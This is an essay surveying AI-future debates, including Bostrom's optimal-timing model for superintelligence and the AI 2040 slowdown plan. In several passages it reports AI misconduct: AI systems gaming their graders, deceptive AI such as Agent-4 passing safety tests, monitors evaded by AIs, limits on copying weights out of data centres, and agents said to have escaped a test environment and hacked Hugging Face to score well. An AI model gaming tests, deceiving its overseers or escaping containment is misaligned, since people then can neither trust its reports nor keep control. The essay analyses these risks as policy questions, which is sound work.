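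His team has some evidence for this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists the work under the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two papers are a small sample, and models are improving quickly. Some dangerous skills also need little of the creativity Narayanan has in mind. For example, a computer can easily check whether a hacking attempt has worked, so AI could become very good at hacking before it becomes a good scientist.

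Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In late 2025 the two teams jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk magazine. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that such an AI would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They therefore disagree mainly about whether AI that strong is coming soon, which adoption figures for today's AI can't settle.

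A harsher critique, the LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call their own worldview "almost tautological" and say that the opposite worldview can seem just as obvious to people who hold it. This is candid, but a view that is almost tautological is harder to test. Slow adoption supports it, while very fast progress inside an AI company could count as the exception it allows for.

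### If progress stalls as well

Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict that AI will stop improving. When many people turned to their essay after being disappointed by GPT-5 in 2025, the two replied that these readers might have misunderstood it. The Centre for Future Generations describes a stall in Plateau, a scenario with a calm and a chaotic ending. In this scenario, companies run out of good text to train on, AI systems often learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering the task, and progress has largely stalled by late 2026. That already looks too pessimistic about the technology, but the scenario is still useful for picturing what limited AI might do once people had time to get used to it.

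In the calm ending, doctors use AI for diagnosis where the law allows and learn to check its recommendations. Small models run on phones without an internet connection, and communities adapt them to their own languages, which would remove two of the obstacles poor countries face. But the story has no wave of new cures. AI doesn't create a new bioweapon either, partly because biological models still can't simulate particular viral mutations accurately, which would also hold back vaccine designers.

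Power stays fairly dispersed in this ending. The biggest AI companies survive the crash in investment better than their smaller rivals, but free models limit what they can charge. AI tools mostly help writers and artists without replacing them.

The chaotic ending is closer to what Thompson fears. An open model starts to circulate with its safeguards removed. Its maker urges everyone to improve their cybersecurity, but few do. Ransomware hits shops, delivery networks and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers. Small firms have to buy protection from the large AI companies.

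In the chaotic ending, governments and a few companies gain power over everyone else, though people don't lose control to a machine in either ending. Kapoor and Narayanan warn of a similar sequence, in which governments neglect resilience and then feel forced to impose heavier and less effective restrictions. The scenario's ban comes too late to contain the model that caused the trouble, because nobody can take back the copies already online.

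## Bostrom's calculation: how much risk the medical gains would justify

Slowing AI down would delay any cures it could bring, and about 170,000 people die every day. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) calculates how much risk of extinction would be worth taking to get the cures sooner. While some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, Bostrom compares it to dangerous heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation will also die, only later.

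Bostrom calculates from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, and he left the impersonal calculation for possible later work.

### The 97% limit

Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average. (Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference.) Superintelligence then either kills everyone at once, with probability x, or gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, at which people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if

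(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general rule allows for changes in how good life is. Let m0 be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m1 the rate after a successful launch. At a constant death rate, the average remaining life is one divided by that rate, so here m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching is worth q0/m0 and launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1, so launching is better if

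x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

The limit depends heavily on what the medicine achieves. If it adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also makes life twice as good, the limit rises to 67%. With the 150-year lifespan that Amodei guesses, a 30-year-old would have 120 years left, which also gives a limit of 67%.

Bostrom told a critic that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis would be misleading. The rule shows only that average life expectancy would rise, and it compares launching now with never launching.

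### Waiting for safety research

If research makes superintelligence safer every year, waiting a while may beat both of those choices. Let p0 be the risk today, and suppose it falls by a fraction g each year. In continuous terms the risk after t years is p0 × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). People go on dying at the rate m0 in the meantime. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

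(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r),

or immediately if it is already lower.

If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. A society that starts with a 20% risk should wait eight months, and one that starts with a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk halves every year, the threshold is about 3%, but the risk falls to that level quickly. The wait is longest when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. For a 99% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, the best delay is 58 years.

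### The real death rate is lower

A death rate of 1 in 40 means that 2.5% of people, or more than 200 million, die every year. The real figure is about 62 million, or 0.75%. Bostrom's model gets the average remaining life right but spreads the deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. The paper doesn't discuss this difference, and the figures in the next two paragraphs are a rough check made for this report.

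The lower rate leaves the 97% limit unchanged, because that limit depends only on average lifespans. But it means far fewer people would die because of a delay. On a plain count of lives, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of at most 0.75% of the people now alive, so it would save lives overall if it cut the risk of universal death by more than about 0.75 percentage points. At the model's death rate, it would have to cut the risk by up to 2.5 points.

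If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the real death rate lowers the risk threshold for launching from 19% to about 6%. The best delay grows from eight months to about eleven years. Accounting for the rise in people's death rate as they age would shorten the delay a little, but it would still be around a decade. Bostrom's other recommended delays are probably too short for the same reason.

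### Impatience, better lives and the value of extra years

Many people care less about benefits that come later. If a year of life counts 3% less for each year of delay, 1,400 more years of life are worth about 33 years in present terms, and 40 more years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as an ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much, so society should wait longer before risking everyone's lives for it. But if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, impatience can make an earlier launch best, because people want the better life soon.

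Extra years may also matter less to someone who already has plenty. To represent this, Bostrom raises a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical value from health economics. Doubling the total then multiplies its value by only about 1.7 (2^0.74). A coin flip between twice as much life and immediate death is therefore a bad bet, as most people would agree.

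The table adds these refinements one at a time. The delays come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for the case where the risk falls by 10% a year. The limits in the second column follow from the paper's formulas.

| Refinement, added to those above it | Highest risk worth taking if the risk never falls | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
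| Safety progress only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is twice as good after the launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years lose value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A 3% discount rate alone more than halves the 97% limit. The delays change less, but the risk at launch is still high. In the bottom row, a society that starts with a 50% risk waits 8.4 years and then launches AI that has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

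### Fast development, then a short pause

So far Bostrom has assumed that people could switch on superintelligence today. He next separates the time until somebody builds the system from any pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study it directly and get its help, and to slow down once they have solved the easy problems.

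In Bostrom's main examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5 or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. A 50% risk would fall to about 35% after 0.3 years and 26% after 1.3 years. Five more years at 5% a year would only reduce it to 20%, so if the system already exists, the best pause in this case is 1.3 years.

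The same assumption favours reaching the system sooner. Suppose the system is five years away and the risk is 20% today. If people could choose the pace of development, the best plan in the model would be to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At an 80% risk, speeding up isn't worthwhile in this example, and the best pause is three years.

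The advice is sound only if the assumed burst of safety progress happens. *AI 2027* gives some reason to expect this, since the researchers in the slowdown ending get their proof by questioning copies of Agent-4. But in the race ending, people have the same system and learn too little from it. Bostrom's model also assumes that all the danger comes at launch, but a system that can escape or deceive its makers may be dangerous during the pause. He acknowledges that a real launch would be more gradual.

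Someone also has to be able to pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the present lead is only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses he calculates. A government moratorium could last longer, and an international ban longer still, at the risk of becoming permanent or requiring oppressive enforcement.

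He lists over a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, companies might move to less careful countries, or armed forces might get an exemption and continue in secret. Chips and methods might also keep improving, so AI would advance suddenly when the pause ends. A commenter replied that many of these describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would stop work on chips and methods too. The objection is fair, but a government has to choose a policy without knowing whether it will succeed.

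### What tests can add

Safety work can also reveal how dangerous a system is. In the last version of the model, people don't know the system's initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with risk r fails the test with probability r.

For example, suppose a system is equally likely to have a risk of 5% or 80%. It passes the test 95% of the time in the first case and 20% of the time in the second. After one pass, the chance that it is the safer kind is

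0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%,

and the average risk drops from 42.5% to about 18%. The same test would hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, since both systems usually pass.

Tests can shorten the wait before launch as well as lengthen it. In one of Bostrom's examples, they shorten the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. In another, they lengthen the delay from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. The best policy makes the launch date depend on the results, which helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

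Bostrom's model leaves out deception. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* does good work while hiding its aims, and a system like that might pass most tests because it is capable. If dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones, passing is no evidence that a system is safe.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about wealth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

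In a simple version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as 1% of the value of a year of life is less than 10% of a year's consumption, so the planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If it is worth six times at the start, the planner should run AI at first. But the ratio rises as people get richer, because each further purchase matters less and they have more to lose.

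If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption after 40 years. By then society has accepted a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If well-being is instead a constant minus the reciprocal of consumption, extra consumption loses value much faster, so the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

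Jones's planner tolerates far more risk once AI also reduces deaths, because a rich person may value another 40 years of life much more than extra money. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life without increasing wealth, a 50% risk of immediate death would leave average life expectancy unchanged. The case for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on medical gains, and it weakens if AI mostly provides cheap goods and services.

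### Future generations

On an impersonal view, extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born later. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a one-year delay uses up a millionth of its future. The delay would be justified if it cut the extinction risk by more than one in a million, a threshold 1/7,500 of the 0.75 percentage points in the plain count of lives. Other dangers that superintelligence could prevent would continue during the delay, which would raise this threshold. Even so, Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays can be right on this view if they make extinction less likely.

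Bostrom's critics think the omission determines the result. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic compared the person-affecting view to not caring whether staying alive means killing other people. The critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's whole future on a slim chance of immortality. He also objected that Bostrom often states his conclusions without adding that they hold only on this view.

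Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth, but that it could be one voice in a "moral parliament" of several ethical theories. He added that governments are closer to it than to full concern for the distant future, since they spend far more on living citizens than on problems such as nuclear waste. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Another commenter cited some evidence on Bostrom's side, from research by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, didn't find human extinction uniquely bad.

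But even slight concern for the future changes the answer. One commenter reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the delay grew from eight months to eleven years, and people's remaining life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Using the real death rate, with no concern for future generations, also gives a delay of about eleven years. The commenter also found a mistake in one of the paper's tables, where a delay of 14.3 years should be about 31.

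Bostrom accepts that grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but replies that the young might want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. This argument covers concern for particular relatives but not a wish that humanity should continue, which he says belongs in the separate analysis he hasn't done.

### Who would agree to the operation

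Nobody could opt out of superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in the discussion that the comparison leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a planner decide. Bostrom answered that a patient may want to know the odds before choosing, and that one can work out the consequences without settling who should decide. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither fair nor ideal. His reply defends the calculation without showing that anyone has the right to act on it.

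Consent matters more because people's interests differ so much. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone. She currently loses almost no life expectancy by waiting, so she should wait as long as the risk is falling at all. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying each year should prefer to launch at a 20% risk, unless another year of research would cut that risk by about nine percentage points.

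Bostrom says that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward. He rejects the opposing view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, which would favour the young and a longer wait. One of his reasons is that old age would no longer mean illness and loneliness if the medicine worked. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

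The argument about the poor depends on their receiving the treatment. Suppose only a tenth of people got the 1,400-year lives and everyone else kept their 40 years. Average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years, and the simple rule would allow any risk below 77%, even though nine people in ten would face that risk and gain nothing. As the clinics in Kenya show, getting treatment to patients can be harder than diagnosing them.

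Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the share of people who die. The 97% rule would then favour killing 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the rule measures only life expectancy, that such a plan would have very unequal outcomes, and that killing people on purpose may differ morally from letting technology advance. These are good replies, but each relies on a value the simple rule leaves out.

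### Survival without influence

In the model, a launch leads either to death for everyone or to a longer and better life. A commenter argued that this leaves out permanent servitude, perhaps because a few powerful owners have aligned the AI to themselves. Another replied that the economic reason for servitude disappears once machines do everything better than people. The first commenter answered that powerful people also enjoy being dominant.

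Bostrom's formula can't represent a life worse than death, because it assumes that q0 and q1 are positive. It is easy to extend. Let d be the chance of a 1,400-year life in which each year is as bad as a year today is good. If good outcomes are no better per year than life today, launching is worthwhile only if

x + 2d < 97%.

The limit for servitude alone is then about 49%, or about 9% if each year of it were ten times as bad. Longer lives would prolong the bad outcome as well as improve the good one.

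The model has the opposite problem with comfortable disempowerment, which it can count as a large gain. If people lose all influence over their future and find life half as good as a result, but live for 1,400 years, they gain the equivalent of 700 good years in the model. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100% under his assumptions, since such a system might not kill everyone. That could be right for someone who cares only about a long and pleasant life. Anyone who also wants a say in how the world is run would have to decide how many years of life that is worth, and the paper doesn't explain how to do so.

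### Longer lives without superintelligence

Several commenters objected that superintelligence isn't the only possible way to live longer. People could put more money into research on ageing, or freeze the dying in the hope that later doctors can revive them. Bostrom agrees that progress on either would be a good reason to wait longer, but says that ageing research has been slow and that very few people choose to be frozen, even though existing methods might already work. He also worries that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation during a long wait.

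Bostrom says that if people became confident that a medical breakthrough would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. That wait would lead to no more deaths than a wait of under ten years does now. But a commenter pointed out that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail.

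This gap matters because Bostrom deliberately draws no sharp line between superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Amodei expects medical progress to come from powerful AI, which might arrive before superintelligence. If that AI could deliver many of the cures, people could wait for superintelligence with a lower death rate. This happens in *AI 2040*, where medicine keeps advancing during a decade-long delay. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of the final system would cut deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass long trials. But treatments from a superintelligence would have to pass trials too, yet in his model the death rate falls as soon as it launches.

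### What AI researchers expect

Most expert estimates of the risk are far below 97%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

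The survey is from 2023, before much of the recent progress, and most of the researchers invited didn't reply. People who are good at building AI also aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects on society. Some questions combined extinction with severe and permanent disempowerment, two outcomes that Bostrom's model treats very differently.

If the risk is 5 or 10%, launching is better than never launching in every version of the model above, even if medicine adds only 20 years of life. But waiting may be better than launching now. Suppose research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. If we simply count lives, a year's delay would reduce a 10% risk by one percentage point, which is enough to justify the deaths in the meantime, but it would reduce a 5% risk by only half a point, which isn't quite enough. Two researchers who both think a good outcome is much more likely than a bad one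 could therefore disagree about whether to wait, and the survey figures don't show how fast either of them expects the risk to fall.

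## AI 2040: expert-level AI used for a decade before superintelligence

If AI no smarter than the best human experts could deliver most of the cures and wealth, people could delay superintelligence without giving up much. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published for the AI Futures Project in July 2026, applies this idea in a year-by-year scenario where the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors recommend this course but think it probably won't happen.

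Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the story but isn't one of its six authors, explains its ground rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American government makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves as they plausibly would, including by cheating when that benefits them.

### From a rushed deal to superintelligence

In 2027 and 2028, AI changes many office jobs roughly as it is now changing programming, but it still needs people to manage it. AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 election. After several alarming incidents, the president decides that the United States is losing control of the technology but can't slow down alone without letting China overtake it. The president therefore proposes joint rules to China. According to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029.

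The deal depends on tracking chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can restrict sales to licensed customers and send inspectors. Most existing chips sit in data centres that are too large and use too much electricity to hide, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. Alexander reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments move the chips they find to licensed sites, where each country's inspectors can see what the other is training. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1% to the price of each new data centre.

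In the early 2030s, the two countries let companies build more capable AI, up to a ceiling that both raise at the same pace. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the top human expert in nearly every profession, a level it would have reached in 2030 without the deal. After that, companies can make more copies of the AI but can't make it smarter, while researchers use it to study alignment. In 2040 governments hand some final powers to AI that they trust, and superintelligence follows soon after. The complete pause lasts about five years, although Kokotajlo describes the whole of the 2030s as the decade of top-human-level AI.

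### Why expert-level AI might be enough

Kokotajlo argues that AI doesn't have to be smarter than people to transform the economy, because it can be cheaper, faster and far more numerous. The AI workforce grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots, so it could double once or twice a year. Suppose AI does 1% of the world's work at first, its workforce doubles every year and people's output stays the same. The economy then grows by 1% in the first year, 14% in the fifth and 84% in the tenth, by which time AI does over 90% of the work.

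In *AI 2040*, growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33. (Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* gives 50% for 2032.) Governments then limit it to about one doubling a year, partly because uneven growth could start another arms race. In Alexander's example, America grows by 150% a year and China by 100%. After ten years America's economy has gained on China's by a factor of

(2.5 / 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9,

enough to crush its rival. A footnote in the scenario, which a reader quoted beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement, has the average person becoming about 200 times richer during the 2030s. That works out at 70% a year.

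Other economists' models give far lower figures. RAND simulated a world in which AI could replace workers completely, and growth averaged only 3.8 percentage points more than in a world where AI merely assisted them. Latham-Proença's central scenario, in which machines take over every task, adds 16 points. Windfall Trust reports that critics also dispute how much automated research would achieve and how quickly AI would spread. But the case for waiting doesn't depend on 85% growth, because any shortages of land, energy and materials that held back a billion artificial experts would probably hold back a superintelligence too, at least at first.

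Something similar is true of medicine. The AI available during the pause is close to the powerful AI in Amodei's medical forecast, and even a superintelligence would have to wait for trials of its drugs. These two points are the best argument that expert-level AI could deliver most of the gains. But the need for trials also makes the scenario's medical dates doubtful. Alexander promises a cure for cancer by 2035. To meet that date, a drug that spent six years in trials would have to enter them by 2029, well before the AI that is supposed to design it exists.

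The slowdown delays expert-level AI as well as superintelligence, and with it new medical treatments. At the present rate, about 310 million people die in five years. If earlier treatments could have saved a tenth of them, the delay would lead to 31 million deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. Judged only by the number of lives saved, the slowdown would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points.

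A reader at Astral Codex Ten raised a different drawback. If AI progress turns out much slower than AI 2040 predicts, a slowdown would delay useful inventions without preventing an intelligence explosion. In that case, the ceiling would do little harm because companies would rarely reach it, but the limits on chips would do more.

### Jobs and the citizens' dividend

By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. By then the government has capped the number of chips and robots and made companies buy tradable permits for them. In the passages in Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, most of the permit fees go to American adults as a citizens' dividend, which starts at $45,000 a year in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035. Alexander's figures, adjusted for a steep fall in prices, are $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.

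Alexander's figures are hard to reconcile with the scenario's growth rates. Paying $1.6 million to each of about 260 million adults would cost $416 trillion a year, nearly 14 times the size of today's American economy. Growth of 50% in 2032, 85% in 2033 and 100% in each of the next two years would make the economy about 11 times its 2031 size, so the dividend would take roughly the country's entire output. The adjustment for falling prices may explain the difference, but the dollar amounts are a poor guide to what people could buy.

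The way the government raises the money is more convincing. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) finds that a basic income is easier to fund when a few firms control most advanced AI, because competition reduces the profits available to tax. The plan calls for many competing AI companies, but if the government limits the supply of chips and robots, permits stay valuable however hard the companies compete, and the government collects the money. Nearly everyone's income would then depend on the limit, so voters would have a strong reason to defend it.

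Voters might not be able to defend the dividend if the state no longer needed their work. As reassurance, Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* cites the example of pensioners and notes that taxpayers pay for a legal system that punishes anyone who refuses to contribute. It adds that people might reasonably want a stronger guarantee.

Other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls including these countries a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, which gives little reason to expect the payments to last. Kokotajlo expects even Americans to be rich but bewildered, living in new apartment buildings built by robots while new ideologies, many of them devised by AI, replace the old ones.

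### Four principles and the routes they should close

The plan has four principles. The table matches each one to the main route to disempowerment that it addresses.

| Principle | What it requires | Route it should close |
|---|---|---|
| Buy time | No rapid intelligence explosion | Sudden takeover, because researchers have longer to find and fix misalignment |
| Open research | Companies publish how they train their models | Concentration of power, because outsiders can look for secret loyalties |
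| Broad diffusion | Companies in several countries reach similar capabilities | Concentration of power, because nobody has a monopoly on the best AI |
| Reversibility | Each side can destroy the other's newer data centres if the deal fails | Sudden takeover or a seizure of power in a second, faster race |

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls open research the plan's "beating heart". Under the plan, data centres that serve customers keep most conversations private. Those that train models reveal nearly everything but withhold the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, so that criminals can't copy the AI and remove its safeguards. Anyone can pay to run experiments on the newest models.

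Openness also changes what companies want to build. If a company had to publish its methods, using one like OpenBrain's unreadable reasoning in *AI 2027* would make its AI harder to supervise, and every rival would copy the improvement.

The plan is meant to spread AI widely through openness and a slower pace, which together should let other companies catch up. *Plan A by AI 2040*, an independent review, estimates about a 70% chance that this would produce many roughly equal AI systems, and warns that the claim is controversial.

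The plan includes reversibility because chips would keep accumulating during a pause. If two countries were a year from superintelligence in 2029 and resumed the race in 2033, they might need only a month. Kokotajlo therefore wants new chips to stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. As a cruder safeguard, America could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's data centres without attacking the other's home territory. Kokotajlo expects the threat of shutdown or seizure to hold the deal together, since both sides would have more to lose each year. But by 2037 carrying out the threat would destroy much of the workforce that feeds everyone, so a government might hesitate even when it should act.

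None of the four principles rules out gradual disempowerment. With 92% of Americans out of paid work, people have mostly lost the leverage that came from being needed as workers. Kokotajlo relies on the dividend to give them some economic power, and on honest AI advisers to help them judge politicians. In the story, voters also make politicians answer questions while connected to reliable lie detectors. He admits that powerful people could instead use the detectors to find and remove whistleblowers.

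### Why the authors don't want to wait longer

Alexander gives four reasons for finishing within a decade or two:

1. Treaties break down. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
2. A country could use its hidden chips to build superintelligence in secret. The AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade.
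3. Chips and methods keep improving. Once a university's computers are powerful enough to train dangerous AI, inspectors can no longer check everyone.
4. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers continue in the meantime, and AI might have helped prevent them.

The second and third reasons depend on how much governments are willing to restrict. If they could agree to the rest of the plan, they might also agree to stop making better chips, which would leave a secret project with less computing power. Alexander replies that halting such progress completely could require authoritarian measures or slow the whole economy. The first reason is harder to avoid because a longer pause gives more new leaders a chance to abandon it.

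### The other plans and the authors' odds

The president in the story has four alternatives. Under Plan D, the default, American companies race through an intelligence explosion. Plan C adds safety rules mild enough to keep America ahead of China. Plan B combines such rules with efforts to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage. Plan S stops the development of new AI but lets people keep using existing systems.

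Kokotajlo has some sympathy for Plan S, which would spare people the upheaval of the 2030s. His main objection is that a new president might cancel it before anyone had solved the problems it was meant to allow time for. He rejects the charge that the slowdown is hostile to growth, telling Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

AI 2040 puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at between 5% and 20%. Kokotajlo cites a chance of about 15% that the plan, if followed, ends in total catastrophe, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. These figures are personal guesses, and together they imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo still prefers the plan because he thinks that under present conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people.

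### Would the two governments agree?

The host of a Lawfare podcast joked that he loved the scenario's assumption that governments adopt its policies. The assumption is useful for testing whether the plan would work, but it doesn't make governments more likely to adopt the policies.

China has a plausible reason to accept the deal, since it is behind and open research would give it America's methods, though America would keep its lead in chips. But Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders currently believe that waiting favors them and don't take loss of control very seriously. If so, they have little reason to want a deal. American leaders may be even harder to persuade because they are ahead. Kokotajlo argues that nearly all of them still have something to fear, whether a rogue AI, a war with a desperate rival or a fellow American who uses AI to become dictator. This includes a president who wants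 to rule the world, because a company's chief executive might take power instead.

His group has run about 100 war games. In quite a few of them, the United States and China agreed to a drastic shutdown, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue. This suggests that leaders' views can change very fast in a crisis, though players in a game don't answer to voters or shareholders. The two countries' real talks in 2026 have had much smaller aims.

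A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and would connect them only if they already believed in a race to superintelligence. Richard Ngo, another critic, thinks domestic concerns may drive AI policy more than rivalry does. Kokotajlo largely agrees and says he would now have America regulate first and approach China afterwards. For example, a law could require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, compared with perhaps half for each now. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50%. He argues that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones.

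That version seems easier to start. It doesn't need a treaty or new inspection equipment, and voters who dislike AI companies might support it whatever they think of superintelligence.

### Hidden chips and published methods

The deal can tolerate some cheating, because a country with 1.5% of its chips in secret sites would have far too little computing power to keep up with the open projects. Smuggling could still prevent an agreement, because China may not know where all its smuggled chips are. It then couldn't prove that it wasn't hiding them, even if it wanted to comply.

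Open research makes a secret project more dangerous because the project can use whatever others publish. *AI 2040 transparency plan* very roughly estimates that 67% of progress in methods would leak under full openness, 47% if auditors publish edited reports, and 14% if researchers have to stay inside sealed sites. It still favors full openness because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects. Officials who can't share what they know have to rely on advice from the companies they regulate.

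Inspecting huge data centres is sensible as long as progress depends on them. If somebody published a method for training dangerous AI on a few thousand chips, the training could happen in buildings the inspectors weren't watching. The main protection in AI 2040 is to slow research into new methods, so that there is less to leak. But with AI systems as good as the top human experts doing research, regulators would have to recognise a dangerous idea before anyone published it.

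### Keeping expert-level AI in check

The pause depends on people controlling AI that they can't yet fully trust. At first, AI systems from rival companies and countries monitor one another, and specialists train other systems to try to get past the monitors. Researchers then adjust the training until the AI seems honest and they can mostly follow its reasoning. Kokotajlo calls this alignment "non-robust" because nobody can prove that it would hold in a new situation. Finally, vast numbers of these systems work on designs that people can prove safe.

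Members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed something close to Plan S, doubt that the process would get past its early steps. According to Kokotajlo, they expect officials to approve AI that only looks aligned. A misaligned AI would then be doing the alignment research, as in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of human research alone probably wouldn't be enough, so the AI's help would have to be genuine. Having rival AIs monitor one another would make deception harder, but AIs trained in similar ways might share the same faults.

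Physical security would help prevent an AI from escaping. Alexander says it would take decades to copy a model's weights out of a guarded data centre over the network. The transparency plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, copying a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take 23 days. It would take decades only if the model were several hundred times larger or the guards gave each user a tiny part of the connection. The guards would also publish a record of all outgoing data, which might expose a theft sooner than the speed limit would stop it.

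The bigger difficulty is that most of the AI acts in the outside world, where it designs products, runs companies and directs robots. The plan also lets many lower-risk systems work without keeping records. An AI can cause harm through the instructions it sends out, even if it never leaves its data centre. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to score well on a test. Kokotajlo thinks such systems will have much more ambitious goals once people let them run companies for years at a time.

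### Who would own the companies

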